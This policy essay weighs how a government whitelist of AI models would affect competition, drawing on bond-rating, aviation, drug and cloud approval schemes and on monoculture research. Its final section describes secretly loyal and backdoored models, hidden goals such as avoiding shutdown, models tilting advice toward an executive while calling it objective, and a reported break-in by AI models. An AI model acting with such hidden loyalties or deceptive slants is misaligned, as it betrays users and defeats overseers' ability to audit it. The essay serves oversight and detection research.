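Most proposals would exempt small developers through a threshold based on computing power, revenue or spending. This largely solves the problem of the fixed fee, because the developers still covered are large enough to afford it. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $10 million approval would equal 1% of that budget.

The exemption helps less with delay, which takes a similar share of revenue from companies of any size, or with the risk of refusal. It can also give companies just below the threshold a reason to sell to an incumbent. Under a rule that starts at $500 million, a company earning $490 million a year would need approval if it grew by a few percent. Selling itself to an incumbent that already has an approval department might look better than building one, and the exemption would then have only postponed the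 loss of a competitor.

A generous exemption also creates a safety risk, because training keeps getting cheaper. Ball expects even abilities like those of Mythos to need far less computing power within 6 to 18 months, so a small exempt company might eventually build a model that is just as dangerous.

### Concentration without a whitelist

Vipra and Korinek thought the economics of training alone might leave only one or a few producers of the leading models. If so, some of the developers that the approval requirement drove out would have failed anyway, and the whitelist would not have caused all of the concentration that followed.

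They were right about the small number of leaders, but the order of those leaders has changed. In mid-2023 they described OpenAI as the clear leader and Anthropic as a smaller competitor. By July 2026 Anthropic reportedly had the higher revenue. You and Bye connect Anthropic's growth to coding agents, which seem to have become much more useful around the release of its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Four extra months of review would have kept Opus 4.5 off the market for most of that quarter, and OpenAI might have kept its lead. A whitelist can therefore weaken competition without reducing the number of developers, by making it harder for the second-largest developer to overtake the largest.

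Protecting a market leader can also keep useful inventions from the public. Corrigan cites AT&T, whose telephone monopoly paid for the Bell Labs research that led to the laser and the solar cell. The company also invented an answering machine and a speakerphone but held them back for fear of damaging its existing business. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents, and later innovation building on them rose by 15% in fields outside telecommunications. Corrigan adds that more competition isn't always better for innovation, since very strong competition leaves firms with little money for research.

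### Fewer developers, less racing?

Some people might welcome a smaller market for safety reasons. Vipra and Korinek note that competition can push developers to release models quickly and spend less on safety research, while a dominant firm has more reason to care about accidents because it bears more of their cost.

A developer with a larger market share has more reason to prevent accidents, but this effect is probably small. Suppose an accident costs the AI industry $100 billion in lost sales and costs everyone else $900 billion. If the industry's losses fall in proportion to market share, a developer with 10% of the market loses $10 billion and one with 40% loses $40 billion. The larger firm has four times as much reason to be careful, but it bears only 4% of the total harm, and even a monopolist would bear only 10%.

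Even two or three developers can race hard if the reward for leading is large enough. Vipra and Korinek warn that concentration could increase regulatory capture and leave much of the economy exposed to the faults of a single model.

A good approval test reduces the reward for racing more directly, because a developer that skips safety work to finish first can't release its model. A reliable test would provide this benefit with seven developers as well as with three, so it doesn't depend on driving any of them out of the market.

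## What did earlier government approval schemes do to competition and safety?

The United States has approved bond raters, aircraft, medicines and cloud services for years, with mixed results. None of these schemes is much like a whitelist of AI models, but their records are better evidence of how approval affects an industry than invented market shares are.

### Bond raters approved without published criteria

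A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Credit ratings are the closest parallel to AI models because the government recognised a few agencies, and a series of rules then made their ratings hard to do without.

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted brokers to hold capital against losses on their bonds, but less of it for bonds with good ratings. It therefore had to decide whose ratings counted, since a bogus rater could have sold top grades to anyone. The SEC created a new category, the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (White 2003, *The SEC's Other Problem*), and immediately admitted the three main incumbents, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

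SEC staff at first had no specific standards for later applicants and decided case by case, according to the SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003). They recognised four more raters by 1992, but mergers had reduced the list to the original three by the end of 2000. The Canadian firm DBRS joined next, in February 2003. The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) reported that nine raters had been recognised in 30 years, of which five remained.

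The staff gradually developed criteria. The most important was whether the main US users of ratings already considered the applicant credible. White called this a "Catch 22", because those users had little reason to notice a rater before the SEC recognised it. A company selling bonds wouldn't spend its managers' time explaining its finances to a rater whose ratings didn't count.

Partial approval caused a different problem by encouraging a potential competitor to merge with an incumbent. The SEC recognised the British rater IBCA only for banks and other financial institutions, and White says that impatience with this limit was a major reason why IBCA bought Fitch in 1997.

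Meanwhile, the SEC's list became more valuable as it grew from a tool for measuring brokers' capital into a condition of access to much of the bond market. Since 1936 national banks had been unable to hold bonds rated below "investment grade", roughly the top half of the rating scale. Regulators and Congress now adopted the list in rules for insurers, money market funds and mortgage securities. The Department of Education used ratings from listed agencies to judge whether colleges were financially sound enough for student-aid programmes, and El Salvador let a rater register there if the SEC had recognised it.

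The listed raters still made serious mistakes. They rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before it declared bankruptcy in 2001. They later gave top grades to risky mortgage bonds, and Carrier Management (2013) notes that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed them for helping to cause the recession that followed. White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that regulation had put three raters at the centre of the bond market, which virtually guaranteed that their mistakes would have serious consequences. One likely reason for the mistakes is that bond issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s. This rewarded generous grades, and approving more raters would not have removed that incentive.

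### What happened when the list opened

In 2006 Congress replaced the staff letters with a registration system. The SEC must now register any applicant that meets the statutory requirements, unless it finds, for example, that the applicant lacks the resources to produce ratings with integrity. The list had grown to ten credit rating agencies by the end of 2012, and it still had ten at the end of 2024.

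The three original raters lost little ground, according to figures from Carrier Management and a staff report by the SEC (2025):

| Date | Share of outstanding ratings held by S&P, Moody's and Fitch |
|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 98.8% |
| End of 2012 | 96.5% |
| End of 2023 | 94.15% |

The incumbents lost less than five percentage points of market share over sixteen years of easier entry. Based on market shares at the end of 2023, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) was about 3,670, more than double the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

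The total understates competition in some parts of the market. More than three-quarters of the ratings are for government bonds, where newcomers have almost no business. Without those bonds, the three incumbents' combined share falls to just under 79% and the HHI to about 2,300. In the first half of 2024, DBRS and another smaller rater, KBRA, each rated over 40% of new American mortgage-backed securities by value, compared with 15% for S&P and 13% for Moody's. These shares add up to more than 100% because several raters often grade the same security.

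Newcomers did best with newer or specialised products, and worst where customers' own rules named the incumbents. The SEC's staff found that many pension and mutual funds had guidelines naming the big three, and that some bond indices included only bonds rated by specified firms. In 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings, but that didn't change private contracts. Some rules adopted after the financial crisis also added costs that smaller raters found harder to bear.

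Registration also remains a barrier for firms that want to expand. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones, a small rater already on the list, for asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to address any concerns. The refusal may have been justified, since the SEC's *Current NRSROs* lists five orders in proceedings involving the firm since 2012. More competitors don't guarantee better ratings. SEC examiners found that one small rater, which they did not name, had evaluated its analysts in a way that rewarded speed regardless of quality.

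The approval list probably didn't create the concentration by itself. White notes that the number of major raters had stayed between three and five since the 1920s, because a reputation takes years to build and investors prefer to follow only a few rating scales. But once the law required the incumbents' ratings, nobody could tell whether customers would have chosen them anyway.

ChatGPT has rapidly lost web traffic to Gemini, which suggests that AI customers are less attached to their suppliers than the raters' customers were. Opening an AI whitelist might therefore restore competition faster than opening the raters' list did. But while it lasted, the whitelist would be harsher, because the developer of an unlisted model could not legally sell it to anyone, whereas a few unrecognised raters survived by selling their opinions to investors.

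An AI approval body would also differ from the SEC because it would judge the models themselves, whereas the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. White wanted the SEC to recognise raters by how well they had predicted defaults. Bonds default often enough to make that possible, but an AI approval body would be trying to prevent disasters that may never have happened before.

### Boeing's employees as government inspectors

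The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

In March 2017 the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

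The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes several points at which the FAA might have learned of the danger. In 2013 a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had no duty to report the test, even though federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

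The committee's staff blamed regulatory capture, and their evidence is stronger than most. Career FAA officials documented cases in which managers overruled the agency's experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry, and 49% expected safety concerns to go unaddressed.

The approval of MCAS looks more like information capture. The Department of Transportation's inspector general's office found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the arrangement did not give Boeing's authorised employees enough independence.

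In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA more control over which of their employees may act for it, and limits delegation of new safety-critical features. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the inspector general still saw serious weaknesses two months later. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft. An AI approval body would face that problem constantly, because a developer could describe a new ability as a minor update to an approved model.

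Aviation's long-term safety record is nonetheless excellent, which is why the committee's staff called two crashes of a new aircraft within five months extraordinary. Outside investigators examine every major accident, and regulators in other countries can act on their own. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did. The FAA could keep the MAX grounded because airlines can't hide passenger jets. Withdrawing approval from an open-weight model would be harder to enforce, because people can keep copies indefinitely.

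Engineers could have understood MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, from a full description and a few simulator tests. Nobody fully understands how a frontier model produces its answers, so even an honest developer may be unable to give an AI approval body equivalent information.

The MAX also suggests that sellers in a market with few competitors won't necessarily be careful. Boeing had only one large rival, Airbus, but competition with its new A320neo put Boeing under great financial pressure to cut costs and avoid delays.

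### Faster drug reviews and more trustworthy drugs

Before 1992 the FDA typically needed about two years to review a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA committed to deciding most applications by a target date, now ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. Review times roughly halved during the 1990s. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, although a small company could ask the FDA to waive it for its first drug.

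Companies pay the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. But the law authorizing the fee lasts only five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of targets with the industry that provides much of its review budget.

The deadlines may have harmed safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed some of the data. The result suggests that reviewers rushed, but it's too uncertain to show how much harm this caused.

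Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster drug approval under the fee system also saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of 56,000 years at most. A deadline can therefore be worthwhile even if it causes some bad approvals. For AI, the balance would be worse if a bad approval could cause a catastrophe, because one mistake might outweigh the benefits of years of faster access.

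Under OpenAI's 2026 proposal, a developer could start selling if the regulator missed a deadline. Drug companies can't do that today, but the 1938 drug law, still in force in 1960, let them start selling if the FDA didn't object in time. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the makers of the sedative thalidomide that their safety evidence was incomplete, and each time they had to submit more. Her persistence kept the drug off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

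Blocking thalidomide is probably the clearest success of prior approval in these four industries. Kelsey could hold up the drug without proving it was dangerous. She needed only the authority to demand better evidence and the willingness to frustrate a company that wanted to start selling.

Approval also gave buyers information they could not easily get themselves. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and the FDA arranged a review of drugs already on sale. The review found roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years. When doctors can't tell good drugs from useless ones, a company with a good drug and no reputation struggles to win customers. Credible approval helps that company as well as its patients, which is why Carpenter sees the FDA as supporting the drug market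 and not only restricting it.

However, the economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law. Some of the drugs that never reached the market may also have been no loss.

Frontier AI lacks two conditions that help drug approval work. A clinical trial can compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, but no trial can measure how often a model will help start an epidemic. Patents also give drugmakers years to recover the cost of a slow review. If a frontier model earns most of its money within six months, a ten-month review would last longer than that period.

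### Cloud services that need a sponsor

The US government launched FedRAMP in 2011 so that federal agencies wouldn't each have to check the security of the same cloud service. A provider submits to one assessment against public requirements, and agencies can reuse the result. At the middle of the program's three security levels, the assessment covers more than 300 safeguards, such as encryption and login controls.

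FedRAMP's requirements were public, but authorisation still often took a year or more. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that estimates of the cost ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. By early 2025, FedRAMP had fewer than 400 authorised services on its list.

A new provider also usually needed a federal agency to sponsor it. Agencies were reluctant to spend staff time on a product they weren't yet allowed to use, so newcomers faced much the same problem as the unrecognised bond raters. This benefited established cloud companies. Before OpenAI and Anthropic had their own authorisations, agencies could use the two developers' models through Microsoft's and Amazon's approved clouds. This gave agencies earlier access to good models but made AI developers depend on companies that compete with them.

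In 2019 the GAO found that 15 of the 24 largest federal agencies had used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, and one had used 90 such services. A slow approval scheme may therefore reduce safety by encouraging people to use products that nobody has checked.

In March 2025 FedRAMP began a reform called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and lets providers apply without a sponsor. FedRAMP approved more than 100 services in fiscal year 2025, over twice as many as in the previous year, although many came through the older route. In August 2025 it began prioritising AI services, starting with chatbots for routine use by federal employees. This helps agencies get useful tools sooner, but it favours companies that already sell a finished chatbot over those with a more specialised product.

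FedRAMP is a weaker guide to what AI approval would do for safety, because it checks how well a service protects government data. A chatbot could pass every check and still give biased advice or help someone plan an attack. FedRAMP also restricts far fewer sales than a general whitelist would, since a company that fails can continue to sell to private customers.

### When other rules depend on the list

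Unclear criteria did the most damage when other rules made approval essential. In 1976, a credit rating agency without SEC recognition lost little more than its usefulness to brokers. By 2001, lacking recognition could keep an agency out of most of the bond market, yet the SEC still had no formal rule for granting it.

An AI whitelist could spread in the same way. An insurer might cover only hospitals that use listed models, and a bank regulator might accept only listed models for detecting fraud. Relying on the list would save each of them the trouble of judging models. Together, such decisions would make a refusal far more damaging than the original law intended, even if that law covered only a few uses. The raters' experience suggests that abolishing the list later would leave many of the private requirements in place.

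Regulators can try to weaken such habits. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority says a company that plans to hire two or more credit rating agencies should consider at least one with no more than 10% of the market, and must record its decision if it doesn't choose one. This rule is mild because the company can still hire two incumbents.

It was harder for regulators to avoid relying on the applicant's own evidence. Drug companies run their own trials, and cloud providers usually pay their own assessors. The FDA manages this better than the FAA did with MCAS, because it can discuss a trial's design before the trial begins, examine individual patients' results, and inspect the clinics that produced them. With MCAS, Boeing's authorised employees decided what to tell the FAA before the agency knew what to ask.

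Approval schemes worked best when officials could recognise missing evidence, refuse to proceed without it, and learn quickly from failures. A frontier AI approval body could do the first two if it hired good staff and gave them enough authority. Learning quickly from failures would be harder, because a model could give slightly bad advice to millions of people before anyone noticed a pattern, whereas a plane crash makes the news within hours.

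## What happens to bias and error when most people use a few models?

If a whitelist leaves only a few models on the market, a mistake in one of them affects a large share of the population at once. Researchers use the term "monoculture" for a situation where many decisions rely on the same model, or on models that fail in the same ways. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field is planted with the same variety.

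*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a monoculture can make decisions worse in normal conditions, even when the shared model is more accurate than what it replaced. This differs from the farming comparison, which suggests that a monoculture does no harm until something unusual happens.

### Two employers, one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it.

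An invented case shows how this can go wrong. Three people apply, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A firm's own ranking puts the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm is more accurate, at 70%, 17% and 13%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two applicants on the same list. They miss the outstanding applicant whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 13% of the time.

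If each firm makes its own ranking, the firm that chooses first misses the outstanding applicant 40% of the time. The second firm then chooses between that applicant and one ordinary applicant. It chooses wrongly if it ranked the outstanding applicant last (15%) or second behind the remaining ordinary applicant (half of 25%), for a total of 27.5%. Both firms therefore miss the outstanding applicant only 0.40 × 0.275 = 11% of the time. Each firm's own ranking is worse than the algorithm's, but the second firm's separate ranking gives the applicant another chance.

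The firms would adopt the algorithm anyway, as each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant shows:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.5% | 40.9% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.7% | 43.5% |

A firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms use it, and each has a 43.5% chance instead of 44.5%.

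The loss here is small, as it was in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples (about 4%). In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Sharing also leaves everyone better off if the algorithm is accurate enough, which here means ranking the outstanding applicant last less than 11% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that shared models usually do harm, but it does show a gap in the approval procedures described earlier. They examine one model at a time, so the algorithm could pass without anyone noticing what happens when everyone uses it.

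Raghavan has since become less worried. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden concluded that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared ranking leaves as many people unemployed as separate rankings do, though not the same people. A firm can also profit by finding good applicants whom the shared ranking overlooks, so competition should break up a bad monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise found no serious risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it modelled.

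Hedden and Raghavan argue that a monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough to stop "upstart competitors" from gaining a significant edge with a new algorithm. This argument is much weaker under a whitelist, where a monoculture could also last because competitors' new algorithms are illegal.

### The chance of a society-wide failure

Hiring is also a special case because jobs are limited, so rejecting one applicant leaves the job open for another. Medical advice isn't limited in this way. If a popular model misjudges a symptom, everyone who asks about it may get the wrong answer.

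Suppose each approved model has a 5% chance of a serious undetected flaw, the flaws are independent, and users divide equally among the models. With two models, a flaw in either one affects at least half of all users, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With twenty, at least ten models would have to be flawed at once to affect half of all users.

| Number of models | Chance that some users are affected | Chance that at least half are affected | Average share of users affected |
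|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 9.75% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | About 1 in 90 million | 5% |

The average is the same in every row, but failures become rarer and much larger as the number of models falls from twenty to one or two. If harm grows in proportion to the number of people affected, neither pattern is preferable. But some harms grow faster. A bank that misjudges a type of loan loses money, but a whole banking system that misjudges it can cause a recession. After a small failure, unaffected users can also notice that something is wrong, and affected users can switch to other models.

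The figure of 1 in 90 million holds only if flaws arise independently in each model. A shared cause, such as an error in widely used training data, could put the same flaw into every model. If such a cause accounts for one percentage point of the 5%, the chance that at least half of users are affected is about 1% even with twenty models, nearly a million times higher than before.

The approval test could itself cause listed models to share flaws. Every listed model has passed it, so their remaining flaws are disproportionately ones it doesn't detect.

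### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

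The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 résumés and simulated firms that interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may overstate the unfairness.

Studies of newer models have found much the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express what this costs, the study uses a standard formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated judges are worth:

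n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. For these three models ρ was 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven commercial systems 32 real patient cases that clinicians had chosen because they were easy to misread. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and all seven missed a second fracture on one hip X-ray. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, so it is weak evidence about ordinary medical questions, but it does suggest that a patient who asks a second chatbot may get the same mistake. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

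### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Some of the agreement between models may come from hard questions rather than shared blind spots. A surprising event, for example, would make any group of sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data from Kim's study, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some reversed. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would look like a hard question. They concluded that some monoculture remained in a more varied set of 451 models.

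Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, even after accounting for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. The study covered 38 models and ten benchmarks. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most by the study's measure. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, found almost no correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks (0.12), but a correlation of 0.90 among a group of weaker models.

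Models from different companies are therefore probably far from independent, though nobody can give one reliable figure for how much their errors overlap. This weakens both the case for relying on many models and the case against a whitelist. If twenty models would mostly fail together, banning eighteen of them removes less protection than the exposure table suggests.

A whitelist that approved only the most capable closed models would also exclude small open-weight models, whose mistakes differ most from theirs. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised that to 3.8. But the small models are much less accurate. The eleven-model panel was right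 91.5% of the time by majority vote, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves.

### Many models, one metaphor

Models can also give similar answers to requests that have no wrong answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

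Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will always look somewhat alike because they share a topic and a format. Jiang's team had treated similarity scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20–32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored that high. Pairs of answers in Jiang's study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs. Neither team collected comparable answers from people, so it is unknown how much more varied people's answers would have been.

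Even the critics, however, found very similar answers across models. When they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They also found that different instructions made the answers more varied, but most people probably accept the first answer.

### How a developer's values enter a model

Political or moral judgements repeated millions of times could do more damage than a river metaphor repeated as often, which would do little. Developers influence those judgements at several stages.

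A model trained on far more American than Nigerian writing will tend to treat American assumptions as normal. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people, or other models, rate highly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of a set of answers and found that automated raters matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A developer that trains on such ratings may favour one group's taste without intending to.

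Other choices are deliberate. Anthropic trains Claude on a statement of principles that it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. These documents set out, for example, when a model should give its own opinion and when it should only describe both sides. Refusals are also value judgements. Refusing to discuss assisted dying is a judgement about what adults may read about, though users may see only a polite apology.

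Switching to another model helps only if the models lean in different ways. If every approved model leaned toward the same party, a user who compared two of them might take their agreement as a sign that the answer was neutral.

The more people use a model, the more its slant could affect a vote. Suppose a slanted model changes the vote of one user in 50 before a referendum, an invented figure that may well be too high. If 5% of voters use the model, it changes 0.1% of votes, and a rival with the opposite slant may cancel that out. If 60% use it, it changes 1.2% of votes, enough to decide a close result.

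### One test, one style of answer

A whitelist could make a shared bias last longer. An approval body might score medical answers partly on caution, giving full marks for "see a doctor" and fewer for a specific recommendation. Every developer would then train its model to say "see a doctor", because failing the test would mean losing the whole market. Heron, the start-up model imagined earlier, gives more direct advice, which may help patients who can't afford a doctor and harm some who should have seen one. If Heron is refused, nobody finds out which effect is larger. An official test of political neutrality could entrench one idea of balance in the same way.

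Hedden and Raghavan consider this loss of experimentation perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They imagine people who repeatedly choose between two options, such as two treatments, and always pick the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, a few unlucky early results can make them all permanently abandon the better treatment. If separate groups keep separate records, at least one group will probably keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough time, a single group is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better. They add that the problem shrinks if some people ignore the recommendation or the system deliberately tries alternatives. An approval body could do this by allowing limited trials of unusual models, but its officials would have to accept blame for any that went badly.

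Evaluators might make the problem worse by using approved models to grade new ones, which is much cheaper than hiring experts. Kim and colleagues tested this and found that the grading model overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong wherever it was mistaken. So if Heron were better than the approved models, its score would understate its advantage.

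### Are a few models easier to inspect and correct?

Supporters of a short list can reply that a regulator with limited staff would inspect each of twenty models badly. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar argument for monoculture, that investigators can trace a discriminatory result directly to the ranking of a single hiring algorithm, but with many algorithms they have to work out how the rankings interacted. Correction can also be faster, because the developer of a popular closed model can fix it for all its users within hours.

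Suppose that concentrating on two models lets inspectors cut each model's chance of an undetected flaw from 5% to 2%. The average share of users affected also falls from 5% to 2%, so a typical person is clearly safer. But the chance that at least half of users are affected is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, compared with about 1% for twenty less carefully inspected models with the shared cause described earlier. A short list is therefore better at preventing ordinary errors than at preventing a society-wide failure. It looks even worse if the regulator misses a problem that its test was never designed to find, whether an honest mistake or a deliberately planted loyalty.

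Having few models also makes it harder for inspectors to find errors by comparing answers. In the Colombian study, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), so counting votes is a poor way to find the truth. But inspectors can still use disagreement to decide which answers to check. Two similar approved models would disagree less often, and inspectors would get no warning when both were wrong in the same way.

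An approval body could reduce this problem by testing both how many errors a model makes and how those errors differ from those of the models already on the list. The body might then approve a slightly less accurate model because that model tends to be right where the others fail. That decision would be hard to defend in public after the model made a mistake that its more accurate rivals would have avoided.

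## Could an approved model be secretly loyal to someone?

A model is secretly loyal if it has a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called its principal. Such a model might steer a purchasing officer toward the principal's products, or ignore intelligence that would incriminate the principal. It could answer almost every other question well, so it might pass an approval body's tests with high scores.

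### Bias, accident and loyalty

Open bias is easier to deal with than secret loyalty. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model. The bias appears consistently, so an evaluator can find it by asking many political questions.

A model can also favour someone by accident. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight frontier models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. The models could see that the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching a profit target. Across 5,757 trials, reporting to the chief executive was enough to tilt their advice toward that person's interests, without any instruction to do so. They often presented this advice as objective. A new chief executive would presumably get the same treatment, so this bias is not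 loyalty to a particular person.

Finally, a model may hide a goal that training produced by mistake, such as avoiding shutdown. No person benefits from such a goal, and an auditor has little idea what to look for.

Writers use "secret loyalty" in slightly different ways. Banerjee and Aarne reserve it for models that look for chances to help the principal in any situation, and use "backdoor" for hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. The broader definition here covers both, as long as the behaviour serves a principal.

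### From a motive to a threat

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that researchers have neglected the danger of secretly loyal models. They suggest that hostile states and executives at AI companies might have a motive to create them. That motive grows as people hand more work to AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 64% of American federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

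The argument also depends on the attack being possible. Researchers have already given open-weight test models narrow loyalties that auditors failed to find by questioning the models from outside. This is good evidence that narrow loyalties are possible, but not that a frontier model could be made to pursue its principal's interests everywhere. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne thought models still lacked the awareness and independence for that, though they expected this to change soon. The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face a month later suggests it may already be changing, though as far as anyone knows those models had no hidden principal.

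Kwon and colleagues also point to Grok 4, a publicly available model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it sometimes searched the internet for Musk's opinion before answering, as The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reported. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that when users asked Grok "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI called this behaviour undesirable, added an instruction against it and promised to fix the underlying model.

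xAI released a model that gave one man's views special weight and, if its account is right, did so by accident. Journalists noticed within days, so the case is weak evidence that anyone can keep a loyalty secret. An approval body that found the same behaviour before release would have had to decide whether to believe xAI's explanation.

Kwon and colleagues accept that ordinary oversight may be able to handle a loyalty the developer admits to. If a model's published principles required it to favour its maker, customers could leave and governments could object. But neither can respond to a loyalty they don't know about, so the researchers want technical methods for detecting hidden loyalties.

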